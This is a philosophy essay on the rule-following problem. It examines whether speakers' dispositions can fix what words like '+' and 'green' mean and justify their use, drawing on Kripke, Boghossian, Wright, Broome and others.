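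This complaint differs from the error objection that dispositional theories assign the wrong functions to people's words. Guardo is willing to suppose that Warren's theory assigns the right ones. He says it follows only that *if* the correct way to use a word is the way we are disposed to use it in normal situations, then we aren't hopelessly wrong about what our words mean. Warren hasn't shown that the condition is true.

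Guardo denies that he is holding dispositionalists to an unusual standard. Neuroscientists say the brain stores general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, in certain areas of the neocortex. They can support this with brain scans and studies of patients with brain injuries, and they have a rough idea of how the explanation would go. Guardo wants something comparable from Warren.

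It is circular to say that the clear-headed dispositions determine meaning because they produce the right answers. "125" is the right answer only if "+" means plus, and on Warren's theory "+" means plus only because the clear-headed dispositions are the ones that determine meaning.

A dispositionalist could appeal to ideal conditions instead, but Guardo argues that it is hard to specify conditions that are ideal enough but still about the actual speaker. If we imagine Emma with enough extra brain to hold any number, perhaps she would always give the sum, but we are no longer describing dispositions she actually has. If we give her only a very long life and plenty of paper and pencils, we are describing her own brain, but she keeps any incorrigible tendency to make mistakes. Choosing one of these versions because it yields addition would be circular again.

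The dispositionalist could also appeal to standard conditions, the ones in which people usually speak. But long sums would still require composite dispositions, made up of smaller ones, and Guardo doubts that these composites are really dispositions. He compares having one to buying bricks rather than a house. Suppose a speaker would give a wrong answer to a very long sum if she worked through it. It isn't clear why her collection of smaller dispositions should outweigh her disposition to give that answer.

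A reviewer of Guardo's paper suggested a better reply for Warren. Physicists explain heat in terms of molecular motion. To explain why you shouldn't put your hand in boiling water, we can add that heat damages skin and that you don't want yours damaged. Warren could likewise use dispositions to explain what "+" refers to, and then explain why a speaker should say "125" by adding that 68 + 57 is 125 and that she cares about mathematical truth.

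Guardo answers that reference, unlike heat, is itself normative. For "red" to refer to red things just is for it to be correct to apply "red" to them and not to other things, so Warren can't explain reference first and correctness later. This answer is weaker than it looks, because if "correct" only means "true", as many anti-normativists hold, then explaining what "red" refers to already explains which uses are correct, and the only oughts left come from what speakers care about. Guardo himself says that the oughts he has in mind are hypothetical and that he can state the Privilege Argument without mentioning oughts.

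That leaves the question of why some dispositions matter and others don't. One possible answer is that the ones that don't matter depend on the ones that do. If Emma had never been able to add when sober, she would have no tendency to answer sums with numbers after four glasses of wine. But if she had never touched wine, she would still add as she does now. Jerry Fodor built a theory of content on a one-way dependence of this kind. The dependence is a reason to treat Emma's sober dispositions as basic, and it can be stated without mentioning what she means or which of her answers are right.

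Guardo could ask why being basic should have anything to do with being correct. If the dispositionalist is analyzing the concept of meaning, as Guardo thinks she must, the question is fair. If she claims only, as Soames would allow, that dispositions fix meaning in every possible case, she doesn't have to make the connection obvious. But she does need evidence for it, and dependence alone is not much evidence.

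### Mistakes that nobody's condition explains

Warren admits that people can make mistakes even in normal situations, since "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg thinks this admission is fatal. If a speaker can make mistakes in normal situations, something must make them count as mistakes. Berg argues that it can't be her dispositions in normal situations, because those are the dispositions she is acting on. In his view, Warren tries to eliminate errors when he should explain what makes an answer an error, and so Warren presupposes a semantic norm (a standard of correct use) instead of accounting for one.

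The argument doesn't work against isolated slips. Emma's "124" conflicts with what she is disposed to say in almost all normal situations, including ones just like this one. Similarly, a usually punctual woman who is late once is acting out of character, even though only her own habits determine her character.

Berg also describes a speaker who sees cows on a dark, foggy night and calls them "horses". Berg thinks that if Warren appeals to what she would say in a normal situation, Warren is really appealing to ideal conditions. But she has a disposition to call cows "cows" in good light even while standing in the fog, just as a glass is fragile while it sits safely in a cupboard. Warren can appeal to that disposition without idealising her.

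Berg's argument is stronger when the mistake is persistent. He borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, who wasn't clear about the difference between elms and beeches. Suppose a speaker consistently calls both kinds of tree "elms", even on clear days. Warren's theory seems to imply that by "elm" she means *elm or beech*, so she is never wrong. Yet she would agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" is the name of only one of them. If a botanist told her that the tree in her garden was a beech, she would stop calling it an elm. That would be irrational if she had meant *elm or beech* all along, because her old use would have been correct. The same problem arises in arithmetic with Ann, who still drops the 1 and gets 115, however sober she is and however often she checks her sum.

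The natural response is to count more of the speaker's dispositions. The woman with the garden is disposed to defer to botanists, and Ann may be disposed to change her answer when someone points to the missing 1. Berg notes that Warren seems to allow something like this in an endnote to his book *Shadows of Syntax*. Berg objects that the standard of correctness then comes from outside the speaker, and that we would still have to explain how a community comes to have it.

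He is right that the botanists' use of "elm" isn't a fact about the woman in the garden. But her own disposition to defer makes their use relevant to hers, and a dispositionalist could try to explain the botanists' use by their dispositions. Ann doesn't need anyone else's standard, since she already accepts that she has to carry. The harder problem is that people accept bad corrections too. The woman might believe a confident stranger just as readily if he told her that her beech was an elm after all. The dispositionalist has to explain why the woman's readiness to believe the botanist helps to fix what she means while her readiness to believe the stranger doesn't, and can't answer that the botanist uses the word correctly.

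## Can a disposition be a speaker's reason?

Suppose a dispositionalist solved these problems and could say which of a speaker's dispositions fix what the speaker means by each word. We could then work out which answers are correct, but we still might not know whether the speaker has any reason to give them. Ben, who pulled "125" out of a hat, gave a correct answer without having a reason for it.

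In his 2022 essay, Boghossian calls this the really difficult problem in the theory of meaning. He separates two claims that Kripke treats as one. The first is that meaning is normative, in that meaning something by a word sets a standard of correctness for its use. The second, which he calls the *justificatory thesis*, is that a speaker's grasp of the word's meaning must be able to justify her use of it. Boghossian accepts both claims, but he thinks we could have a complete account of correctness and still not understand the justification.

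### Two justifications for one remark

In an example adapted from Boghossian, Grace, who means green by "green", sees a lime in good light and says that it is green. Seeing the lime justifies her belief about its colour. She has also chosen the word "green" to express that belief, when she could have said "red". Boghossian thinks that using language is a rational activity, so on his view she has a reason for this choice too, and what she means by "green" provides it.

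We can separate the two justifications by considering Hugo, who has just started to learn English. He can see the lime as well as Grace can, so his belief about its colour is just as well justified. He knows that "green", "red" and "blue" are colour words, but not which is which, and he guesses "green". Hugo picked the correct word for a justified belief, but he had no justification for picking it. Grace did have a justification, and the obvious explanation is that she knows what "green" means.

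Boghossian compares this role of meaning with perception. Seeing the lime justifies Grace's belief about it, yet we can understand what it is for something to look green to her without thinking about what she ought to believe. So a state can justify something without itself being normative.

Critics who show that meaning doesn't imply an "ought" haven't refuted the justificatory thesis, because meaning might still have to justify what speakers say, just as perception justifies beliefs without prescribing anything. But Kripke can't reject dispositions just because they are descriptive, since that objection would also rule out perception as a justification. He needs to show that dispositions in particular can't justify what speakers say.

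### "I am disposed to say so"

If someone asks Grace why she thinks the lime is green, she can say that she is looking at it in daylight. If they ask why she used the word "green", she will probably say that this is what the colour is called. It would be strange for her to answer, "I am disposed to call such things green."

One problem with that answer is that a speaker could use it equally well to defend a mistake. Ann can truthfully say that she gave "115" because she always drops the 1. Her habit explains why she said "115", but it isn't a reason to say it. As Boghossian puts it, being disposed to do something doesn't imply being justified in doing it.

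Citing a disposition as a reason also reverses the order in which a speaker reasons. If someone asks Emma what she would say when asked for 23 + 41, she adds the numbers, gets 64, and reports that she would say "64". She doesn't think back over her past sums. She finds out what she is disposed to say by working out which answer is correct, so she can't then cite the disposition as her reason for thinking that answer correct.

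Emma can show her working by pointing out that 3 and 1 make 4, and that 2 and 4 make 6. Grace looks at the lime and the word "green" comes to her, without any working she could show. This makes "green" a better test of the justificatory thesis than a sum with two-digit numbers.

A dispositionalist might say that Grace is justified by what she would say under ideal conditions. Boghossian has some sympathy for this as an account of correctness. If ideal dispositions fix what a word means, then the difference between what someone says and what she would ideally say may capture whatever is normative about correctness. But he doesn't think it helps with justification, because he takes our justification for using words to be internalist, so Grace would have to be aware of it. She doesn't normally know what the ideal conditions are, and she can't calculate what she would say in them.

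Grace does know something about the ideal conditions for judging color. She knows, for example, to take a sock to the window to see whether it is black or navy. But the theory's ideal conditions have to exclude every source of error, including those she has never heard of. Even at the window, she just looks at the sock. She doesn't reason that the light is good, that in good light she would say "navy", and that the sock must therefore be navy. She could only find out what she would say by looking at the sock.

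### Knowing what one means

Kripke's readers have turned these observations into arguments against dispositionalism. Zalabardo (1997), in *Kripke's Normativity Argument*, starts from the procedure by which a speaker decides whether a word applies. The procedure can be very simple, such as checking whether something is red by looking at it. Applied to Grace, the argument he finds in Kripke goes roughly like this:

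1. Grace is justified in calling the lime "green" only if she consciously engages with the facts that determine whether the word applies to it.
2. If dispositionalism is true, those facts include her dispositions to use "green".
3. Grace engages with the lime but not with her dispositions.
4. So if dispositionalism is true, Grace isn't justified in calling the lime "green".

Since Grace clearly is justified, dispositionalism must be false.

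The argument conflates two ways of determining whether a word applies. The lime's colour determines whether "green" applies to it, given what "green" means, while Grace's dispositions, if the theory is right, determine what "green" means. Her dispositions may be like the wheels inside the safe's lock, which make a code the right one although nobody consults them. Grace would then need to know what "green" means, but not what gives it that meaning.

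If premise 1 required the speaker to engage with whatever gives the word its meaning, it would exclude far more than dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's theory is likely to face a similar complaint, because speakers don't work out what they mean by "+" from facts about which functions are most natural.

The owner of the safe can look up the code in a note, but it is harder to say how Grace knows what she means. In *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, Guardo illustrates this kind of knowledge with a misunderstanding. A speaker remarks that analytic philosophers have great respect for Schelling's work. His listener, who is thinking of the German idealist Friedrich Schelling, says she has never had that impression. He explains that he was talking about Thomas Schelling, the American economist. What he meant justifies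 his remark, and he knew what he meant without having to form a hypothesis about it.

Emma's knowledge of her own dispositions, by contrast, depends on inference. In his 2014 paper, Guardo adds that the argument works without the notion of justification, as long as people know without inference what they mean. So a dispositionalist can't answer it just by rejecting internalism about justification.

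A dispositionalist could also reply that Emma can know without inference that she means addition, but know of the corresponding disposition only by inference, even if the two are the same state. Similarly, someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O. Guardo excludes this possibility by treating dispositionalism as an analysis of the concept of meaning, but a dispositionalist who follows Soames isn't offering such an analysis.

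Wright's puzzle about self-knowledge is harder to avoid because the dispositionalist has to explain how Emma can tell that she means addition, if meaning addition is a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Wright as saying that people are "effortlessly, non-inferentially and generally reliably authoritative" about what they mean, but meaning something has no distinctive feeling that they could recognise it by. People could recognise water before they knew any chemistry because they could see and taste it. The dispositionalist needs a similar explanation of how people recognise what they mean.

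Guardo disagrees with Wright on one point. He thinks that meaning something is a conscious state with its own feeling, which would give Emma something to recognise. But Kripke's sceptic argues that no special feeling could settle whether she means plus or quus, so it is unclear how she could know from the feeling which of them she means.

In *The Problem of Meaning in the later Wittgenstein*, Boghossian contrasts how meaning appears to a speaker with how it appears to people interpreting her. If a speaker learned that she would never again apply "square" to anything square, she would still be sure that she means square by it now, so from her own point of view, what she means isn't even partly a prediction. But nobody interpreting her would say that she means square by "square" unless she showed some disposition to apply the word to square things. Boghossian suggests that Wittgenstein was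 trying to reconcile these two points of view.

The example threatens dispositionalism less than it may seem to, because dispositions can change. If a manufacturer toughens a fragile sheet of glass tomorrow, the glass is still fragile today. Similarly, the speaker can learn how she will use "square" in the future without learning anything about her present dispositions. But if she learned that she isn't disposed to call square things "square" even *now*, in good light and with a clear head, it would be much less obvious that she could still be sure she means square by the word. To that extent, her authority about what she means seems to depend on her dispositions.

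Wright's own explanation of that authority is that a speaker's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends, and that something similar may hold for what she means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this account. Similarly, a host is authoritative about who is invited to her party because her decision settles the guest list. Wright takes judgement as basic, but judgements already have content, so a dispositionalist would have to explain judgement in terms of dispositions before using his account.

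Guardo thinks the argument is strong against the claim that the mental state of meaning addition consists in dispositions, but weak against the claim that speakers' dispositions determine what the word "+" refers to. People are very confident that "+" refers to addition, but they are just as confident that they and their neighbours are disposed to use it for addition. So he finds no difference between the two kinds of knowledge that could count against a dispositional theory of reference. If he is right, dispositions could still make "125" the correct answer, even if Emma's state of meaning addition cannot consist in dispositions.

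### Justification without awareness

Boghossian, and Kripke as Zalabardo reads him, both assume internalism about justification. Externalists deny that a person has to be aware of whatever justifies her. Siscoe explains in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions* that externalists have long stressed the connection between justification and truth. The clearest example is process reliabilism, roughly the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Siscoe adds that difficulties with this view have led some of its supporters to turn to dispositions.

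Externalism is plausible for many beliefs. Most people who believe that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal have forgotten where they learned it and could give no better reason than that they remember it, but we don't usually call their belief unjustified. Grace may be in the same position with "green". Her disposition to call green things "green" nearly always leads her to the right word, whereas Hugo's guessing would usually lead him to the wrong one. Externalism therefore explains why Grace's choice of word was justified and Hugo's wasn't, without requiring her to cite her disposition or even to know that she has it.

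This reply gives dispositions the justifying role that Kripke thought they couldn't have. But it works only if the other problems are solved first. A tendency to answer "125" is reliable if "+" means plus and unreliable if it means quus, so the externalist can't call Emma's disposition reliable until something has settled what she means by "+".

If a speaker's dispositions settle which answers are correct, her reliability is largely automatic. On Warren's theory, Emma's settled disposition sets the standard for "+", so the answers it produces will nearly always meet that standard. Someone with a settled disposition to answer "5" would be just as reliable by her own standard. This resembles Kripke's complaint that a speaker's present dispositions would give the right answer "by definition". An externalist can reply that a speaker who meant quus *would* be justified in answering "5", and that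 it is no surprise if people rarely go wrong in the simplest uses of their own words. Besides, not all of the reliability is automatic, since Grace also needs good eyesight.

This might not satisfy Kripke. Take Dora again, who never makes a mistake in addition, and suppose that her answers just pop out of her. Her disposition is perfectly reliable, so a simple reliabilist would say that her answers are justified, but they still look like the jack-in-the-box responses that Kripke complained about. In a note, Zalabardo cites Barry Stroud's objection that externalists can reach only a conditional conclusion about their own knowledge. Emma can say that *if* her disposition is reliable, then she is justified in answering "125", but the sceptic can agree with that.

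So the externalist can explain how Emma might be justified, but not how she could defend her answer against the sceptic. This counts against dispositionalism only if some other theory would give her a defence.

### The same problem for everyone

Boghossian doubts that any theory does this easily, and he concedes that the problem may arise for every account of meaning, not only dispositionalism. He says we understand two kinds of justification reasonably well. In one, a speaker's understanding of a word consists in knowing an explicit definition. Someone who defines a square as a four-sided figure with equal sides and right angles can infer that all squares are four-sided. But few words have definitions that people use this way. Grace, for example, doesn't infer that the lime is green from a definition of "green". Even when a word has such a definition, the speaker also has to understand the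 words in it.

In the other kind, perception justifies a belief without inference. According to Boghossian, it can do this because it presents the world as being a certain way. It is hard to see how Grace's grasp of the word "green" could be like that. She sees the lime's colour, but she doesn't see, in the same way, that the word applies to the lime.

Boghossian suggests that a speaker's grasp of the meaning of "green" gives her an *intuition*, an intellectual counterpart of a perceptual experience, that the word correctly applies to the thing in front of her. He admits that this is only "the merest hint" of an answer. It fits what happens when a word seems obviously right, but it doesn't explain how understanding a word produces the intuition or why we should trust it.

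A dispositionalist could say that the dispositions that constitute Grace's understanding might include one for "green" to seem right to her when she looks at something green. The seeming, which she is aware of, would then justify her use of the word, and the disposition would only explain why the word seems right to her. However, the seeming must have a content, namely that the word applies correctly, and the dispositionalist would need to explain that content in terms of dispositions too. The dispositionalist would also have to say why the seeming is more than an urge to say "green", since an urge is no better as a reason than the disposition behind it.

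Other theories of meaning have similar trouble. One theory holds that meaning plus is a primitive state, which can't be explained in other terms. Kripke objects that this makes it mysterious how a speaker could be confident of being in that state. Another theory holds that a speaker means whichever function is simplest. She would then seem to need an inference from her past answers, but people don't make such inferences when they recognise that "125" fits what they mean. So a philosopher who rejects dispositionalism because it fails to justify Emma's answer has no obviously better theory.

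But this doesn't show that dispositions justify anything. It also doesn't count against the sceptic, who can accept that every theory fails because he already holds that nothing justifies Emma's answer. To resist him, a dispositionalist has to show either that dispositions meet the demand for justification or that the demand is a mistake.

### Where justification ends

Wittgenstein rejects the demand for justification, at least in the simplest cases. In §217 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines being asked to justify the way he follows a rule. Once he runs out of justifications, he reaches bedrock and is inclined to say that this is simply what he does. In §219 he adds, "I obey the rule blindly."

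Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, thinks the blindness concerns cases in which a speaker has nothing to work out and can give no reason for her response. His examples include classifying colours and tastes, and continuing very simple series of numbers. He doesn't think Wittgenstein is just describing how such judgements feel. If Wright is correct, Grace's "green" is blind in this sense but Emma's "125" isn't, because Emma can show her working. Each step of that working still eventually rests on something she can't justify further.

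It doesn't follow that Grace has done anything wrong. Wittgenstein says of the words "I am in pain" in §289 that using a word without a justification is not the same as using it without right. Wright quotes a parallel remark from the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, about a game in which a player has to bring something that is the same as what came before. The player has no criterion for calling two things the same, but "to use the word without a justification does not mean to use it wrongfully".

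If this is right, the justificatory thesis is false of the basic uses of words, and dispositionalism can't fail for not satisfying it. That helps the dispositionalist more than the point about rival theories does, because it removes the requirement for everyone, including the sceptic. Grace then needs no reason for her use of "green", though this doesn't make her disposition a reason. Boghossian would reply that her choice of "green" then looks no more rational than Hugo's guess.

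Wittgenstein nonetheless doesn't clearly support a dispositional theory. Wright reads him as basing language on "primitive dispositions of agreement in judgement and action", but points out that Wittgenstein doesn't think a rule requires whatever people agree that it requires. We leave room for a whole community to be mistaken. Wittgenstein refuses to give a theory of what *does* constitute the rule's requirement and says only that this is the language-game people play. McDowell, as Boghossian reports, goes further and denies that we can reach a more basic level at which notions like following a rule no longer apply. On his reading, a person who says "this is simply what I do" is already talking about following a rule, not just about a tendency.

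A dispositionalist can accept what Wittgenstein says about justification but reject his refusal to theorise. She then has to explain what gives Grace the right to use the word "green" when she has no justification for using it. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, because someone could train a parrot to say "green" at green things, and it might be correct as often as Grace is.

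## What separates following a rule from conforming to it?

To *conform* to a rule is to do what it requires, whatever the cause. A parrot that says "green" whenever it sees something green conforms to the rule for using the word. Grace conforms to it too when she calls a lime "green", but most people would say that she also *follows* it. To follow a rule is to do what it requires because the rule requires it, but it is hard to say what this "because" means.

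Comparing two pupils who give the same answers is a better way to isolate the difference between following a rule and conforming to it than comparing a person with a parrot. A parrot differs from a person in too many other ways.

Josh has memorized a table with 10,000 entries, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, but he doesn't know that the entries are sums. When the teacher asks for 68 + 57, he recalls the entry and says "125". Iris has learned to add. She adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, carries the 1, adds it to 6 and 5, and says "125" because that is what adding requires. The two pupils give the same answer for every pair in the table.

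Iris knows by heart that 8 and 7 make 15, so memory alone doesn't distinguish her from Josh. Josh may even be following a rule of his own, to give whatever answer is in the table, but he only conforms to the rule for adding.

Boghossian (2008) explains in *Epistemic Rules* that conforming to a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it. If Iris is tired and writes "124", she fails to conform to the rule for adding, but she is still following it. And any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules. Josh's answers conform to the rule for adding and to countless quus-like rules, but it would be absurd to say that he follows them all.

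The teacher can't find the difference by marking their work either, because she can check both pupils' answers against the rule for adding, and all of them are correct. Boghossian describes a roulette player who bets all her money on 36 on a hunch that it will come up. We can criticise her belief as irrational, although she wasn't trying to follow any rule when she formed it.

### A rule as a reason

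Suppose someone answers an email the moment it arrives. She may just have felt like it, or she may have a policy of answering every email at once. In Boghossian's view, she follows the policy only if she answers because she has accepted it, and this "because" has to give her reason for answering. He sets out four conditions, which for Iris come to this:

Acceptance: Iris has somehow accepted, or internalised, the rule for adding.

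Correctness: relative to what she has accepted, she acts correctly if she does what the rule requires in the circumstances, and incorrectly otherwise.

Explanation: her acceptance of the rule explains her answer.

Rationalisation: her acceptance of the rule also rationalises her answer, meaning that it is her reason for giving it.

Boghossian prefers "rationalise" to Kripke's "justify" because people also follow bad rules. A gambler who thinks that black is due after a long run of reds has accepted a bad rule. The rule makes sense of his bet on black but doesn't justify it. Rationalisation is therefore a weaker requirement than the justificatory thesis. According to Boghossian, a calculator satisfies every condition except Rationalisation. Its internalised rule for adding explains its answers, but it doesn't act for reasons.

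Josh is a harder case than the calculator, because the rule for adding does help explain what he says. Whoever compiled his table added 68 and 57, and if they had used another rule, Josh would have given another answer. But only the compiler accepted that rule. Boghossian has a similar example, in which a scientist who believes in answering emails at once programs someone else's brain to do it. The rule explains why the victim answers promptly, but she isn't following it.

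If Josh later discovered that his entries were sums, and relied on them for that reason, he would be much more like Carla with her calculator. He would have accepted the rule for adding and be using the table to comply with it. On Boghossian's conditions, the pupils therefore differ in which rule each has accepted as a reason, not in how they arrive at "125".

### The regress

This describes the pupils well, but Boghossian thinks it leads to a serious problem. Suppose Iris has accepted the rule by forming an intention: "Whenever someone asks for x + y, give the sum of x and y." The intention is general and mentions neither 68 nor 57. To act on it, she has to recognise that someone is now asking for 68 + 57 and conclude that she should give the sum of those numbers. She may do this instantly and without noticing, but it looks like an inference.

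Inferring is itself a case of following a rule, here roughly "From 'Whenever C, do A' and C, conclude 'Do A'". If following this rule also takes a general intention and an inference from it, she needs another rule for that inference, another inference to apply that rule, and so on, so she would never reach "125".

Boghossian presents the problem as five claims that can't all be true:

1. It is possible to follow rules.
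2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to have an intention, or some other mental state, whose content is general and says what to do.
4. To act on such a state, one has to infer what it calls for in the circumstances.
5. To infer is to follow a rule.

The argument resembles Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Carroll's puzzle is usually read as being about what justifies a rule of inference, whereas Boghossian's arises for bad rules as much as for good ones. Boghossian's puzzle also differs from the plus and quus problem. Even if we grant that Iris's intention is definitely about addition, we still won't know how she manages to act on it. Boghossian finds this thought in §219 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein imagines a rule whose meaning already settles every future step and asks how that would help.

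The regress continues even if the process happens in Iris's brain without her awareness. Wright (2013) observes in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* that the systems in her brain can't complete an endless series of inferences any more than she can. Perhaps some state of her brain licenses each step. If it licenses all steps of a certain kind, her brain has to infer that this step is of that kind. If it licenses only this step, we need to explain how her brain came to license this one out of the countless steps she could take. The natural answer is that it derived the licence from something more general, which would be another inference.

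To escape, we have to reject one of the five claims. Claim 1 is hard to give up, and Boghossian thinks claim 2 adds very little to the idea that someone is following a rule. If we reject claim 3, accepting a rule could consist in having a disposition, since manifesting a disposition requires no inference. But Boghossian objects, as in his Argument from Explanation, that acceptance has to explain the disposition and so can't be the disposition itself. He ends by considering whether to reject claim 4. A general rule could then be someone's reason for acting in a particular case without any inference, but we would have to take this relation as basic, and he isn't sure we can make sense of it.

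Wright rejects claim 5 instead. He proposes that to infer something is to accept it for the reason that one accepts certain other things. A person can do this without any further state that registers those things as good reasons. A woman who wants a beer and thinks there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, and she needn't reflect that they are good. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. This stops the regress, but Wright admits that he has no further account of what it is to act for certain reasons and no others, which is what we want to know about Iris and Josh.

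### Trained to go on

Wright had reached a related problem by another route in 2007. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that we can make sense of rule-following only if it fits what he calls the modus ponens model. A person's reasons must include the rule and a judgement that the circumstances call for it, and she must be able to make that judgement without relying on the rule. Applied to Grace, the model looks like this:

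Rule: if something is green, call it "green".

Judgement: this lime is green.

Conclusion: call it "green".

Grace needs the concept of green to make the judgement. So if the model applied to the simplest uses of words, people would need concepts before they could use any language. Wright thinks Wittgenstein discredited that picture, and he concludes that in basic cases "we do not really follow" anything. He calls this the minor premise problem, after the premise that causes it.

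Iris's "125" isn't a basic case, but she depends on basic cases to reach it, such as recognising an 8. If Wright is correct, nothing guides her at those points, just as nothing guides Josh when an entry comes to mind. The difference between the pupils would then have to come from how Iris combines the unguided steps.

Miller replies that neither Boghossian's problem nor Wright's is genuine. On his view, which draws on McDowell, applying a rule needn't involve any inference beyond the rule itself. Someone properly trained in a practice of following rules of that sort just applies the rule. Miller would say that this is all Wittgenstein meant by denying that following a rule is always a matter of interpreting it.

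Training is a plausible place for the regress to stop. Pupils learn to carry without first being taught logic. But Josh trained too, for months, and he also answers without any further inference. Miller can say that Iris trained in adding and Josh in reciting. That is true, but it assumes the difference we are trying to explain. Miller wouldn't count this against his view, because he doubts that philosophers can explain what a practice is without mentioning meaning, but a dispositionalist has to try to do so.

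### When an answer seems right

The philosopher John Broome thinks that a complex enough disposition can distinguish following a rule from conforming to it. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he argues that a person follows a rule when she manifests a disposition both to act in a certain way and for acting that way to seem right to her, relative to the rule.

The second part distinguishes following a rule from merely being caused to act. In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) describes someone who has to pick a number at random and picks 125. His state of mind disposed him to pick it, but the number doesn't seem right to him as it would if he were answering a sum. He has nothing to check, whereas Iris could check her "125" and recognises that it might turn out to be wrong.

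According to Broome, seeming right consists largely in further dispositions, above all the disposition to stop regarding an answer as right if a check goes against it. A confident person may never check, but she still has that disposition. Broome denies that seeming right is a feeling, and compares it with a journey that seems normal, which may involve no particular feeling. The answer also doesn't have to come from a calculation. A person who knows her tables says "54" at once when asked for nine sixes, and she could check by asking herself again or by taking 6 from 60.

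But if Iris's rule is just whatever seems right to her, she can never get it wrong, and Wittgenstein remarked that we then can't talk about "right" at all. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, answers with the example of a pupil who has to add a long column of numbers. His first answer seems right to him, but he knows he may have slipped, so he adds the column again, and perhaps a third time. The correct answer by his own rule is the stable one that would emerge if he went on repeating the sum. Broome calls the tendency to reach this answer the pupil's *steady disposition*. The stable answer can differ from what seems right to him on a given occasion, so he can make mistakes. If no stable answer would emerge, he has no standard to meet.

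Like Warren, Broome gets a standard of correctness from what someone would settle on, but the standard is only the person's own. Wittgenstein's pupil, who thinks that adding 2 to 1000 gives 1004, may get 1004 every time he checks. Broome would then say that the pupil is correctly following a rule, though not the one his teachers meant. This doesn't trouble Broome, since he wants to know what distinguishes reasoning, including bad reasoning, from other ways one thought causes another.

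So Josh follows a rule on Broome's account. His "125" seems right to him relative to the table, and he would take it back if he looked at the table and found another number. Iris's "125" seems right to her relative to adding. This verdict is sensible, but we need to know what about the pupils makes it true. It can't be the names they use, since Josh may have picked up the word "adding" from his teacher. Having them repeat the sum won't distinguish them either, since both will steadily say "125".

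The pupils do differ in the other checks they would accept. Iris could count up 57 from 68, or subtract 57 from 125 and see whether that leaves 68. If a check gave a different result, she would look for the mistake and withdraw one of her answers. She would correct a classmate or a printed table on the same grounds. Josh would correct a classmate too, but only for departing from the table, and he has no grounds for correcting the table.

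It matters how someone checks an answer. Ann always forgets to carry, so she gets 115 every time she adds 68 and 57 in columns. By Broome's definition, "115" may therefore seem to be correct by her own rule. But if she counted out 68 marbles and 57 marbles and then counted them all, she would get 125. Broome doesn't say which check takes precedence. We might find out by seeing which answer Ann gives up. If she drops "115" after counting the marbles, and wouldn't drop "125" after redoing the sum in columns, then counting, rather than column addition, has authority for her. We can observe this pattern without first deciding what she means by "+".

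### Is "right" a normative word here?

Broome says that "right" in his account refers only to a standard, not to a reason or an obligation. This is his reply to the worry that a dispositionalist who borrows the account may seem to assume what she had to explain. He imagines someone who avoids the lines in the pavement as she walks. Stepping on a line seems wrong to her, relative to her game, but she doesn't think she has any reason to avoid it, and she may tell herself off for being childish. Likewise, Iris's answer can seem right to her without any thought about what she ought to do.

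This is a good answer to anyone who suspects Broome of tacitly assuming an obligation. But Kripke's sceptic can object without appealing to one. An answer seems right relative to adding, and he will ask what makes it adding and not quadding. Philip Pettit and Garrett Cullity raised a similar point with Broome, saying that when the long sum seems right to the pupil, it can't just seem to him that he would steadily get the same answer. Broome agrees that it seems to the pupil that he has conformed to the rule of addition, but says that what it is for the pupil to conform to the rule as he understands it depends on his steady disposition. Broome also says that Kripke's question about what makes a rule determinate is separate from the one he is answering.

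The dispositionalist could try to do without "right" by listing what Iris would do. She would repeat the sum, compare the results, and keep or withdraw her answer. But Iris would also withdraw "125" if someone bribed her or she hit her head, and of these only the recount is a check on her answer. The obvious explanation is that a recount can reveal a mistake. To reduce "seems right" to dispositions, the dispositionalist must explain the difference without appealing to mistakes, which is a version of Guardo's question about why some dispositions count and others don't. So "seems right" does bring back a normative notion, but only that of a standard, which is the part of normativity that hardly anyone denies.

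Ginsborg holds that meaning something by a word is being disposed to use it in certain ways and taking those uses to be appropriate. She openly accepts that this treats appropriateness as a basic notion, one that doesn't depend on grasping any rule.

Boghossian has a different complaint, that Broome has left out guidance. If following a rule is manifesting dispositions, there are only the dispositions, and nothing directs the pupil. Broome asks what else there could be. Everything people do, including what is plainly action, results from their circumstances and dispositions. When someone signs a letter, bodily processes she knows nothing about determine exactly how her fingers move, but she still signs it. This is a fair general defence of action, but it doesn't establish which dispositions amount to guidance, so the argument still has to rest on the details of checking and correcting.

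### Agreement with other people

Other people taught Iris to check her answers, and they correct her when she doesn't. Perhaps she counts as following the rule for adding because she takes part in that practice, not because of anything about her alone.

Kripke's own response to the sceptic goes in this direction. He called it a *sceptical solution* because it concedes that no fact about Iris makes it true that she means plus. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that she means plus, and why saying so is useful to them. Her teacher may say it when Iris's answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and her wrong answers aren't too bizarre. "115" looks like a slip in the procedure that everyone else uses, while "5" doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the usefulness with a customer who wants five apples. She does better with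 a grocer who goes on counting as she does than with one who counts in some quus-like way.

On the sceptical solution, Iris can be confident in an answer and still be wrong, because other people can disagree with her and refuse to accept it. But her teacher must now follow a rule too, about when to say "Iris means plus", and the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the teacher is following that rule and not a slightly different one. Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller all argue that this makes the sceptical solution incoherent. Even if saying "Iris means plus" is more like admitting her to a club than stating a fact, something still has to settle when it is correct to admit her.

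One could turn Kripke's idea into a theory of what makes an answer correct, on which the correct answer to 68 + 57 is the one that nearly everybody in the community is disposed to give. Kripke insisted that he wasn't proposing this. He said that such a theory would be a community-wide version of dispositionalism, open to at least some of the same criticisms.

A community has more time and memory than Iris has, but some sums are too long even for all its members together, so the finitude objection returns. The error objection returns too, because, as Boghossian pointed out in his 1989 paper, what fools one person will often fool everyone else. If everyone would call Berg's cows "horses" in the fog, the theory implies that they would all be correct. Kripke's objection was that one person's tendency to say "125" doesn't make it what she should say, and if that is right, it is unclear why a million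 such tendencies would.

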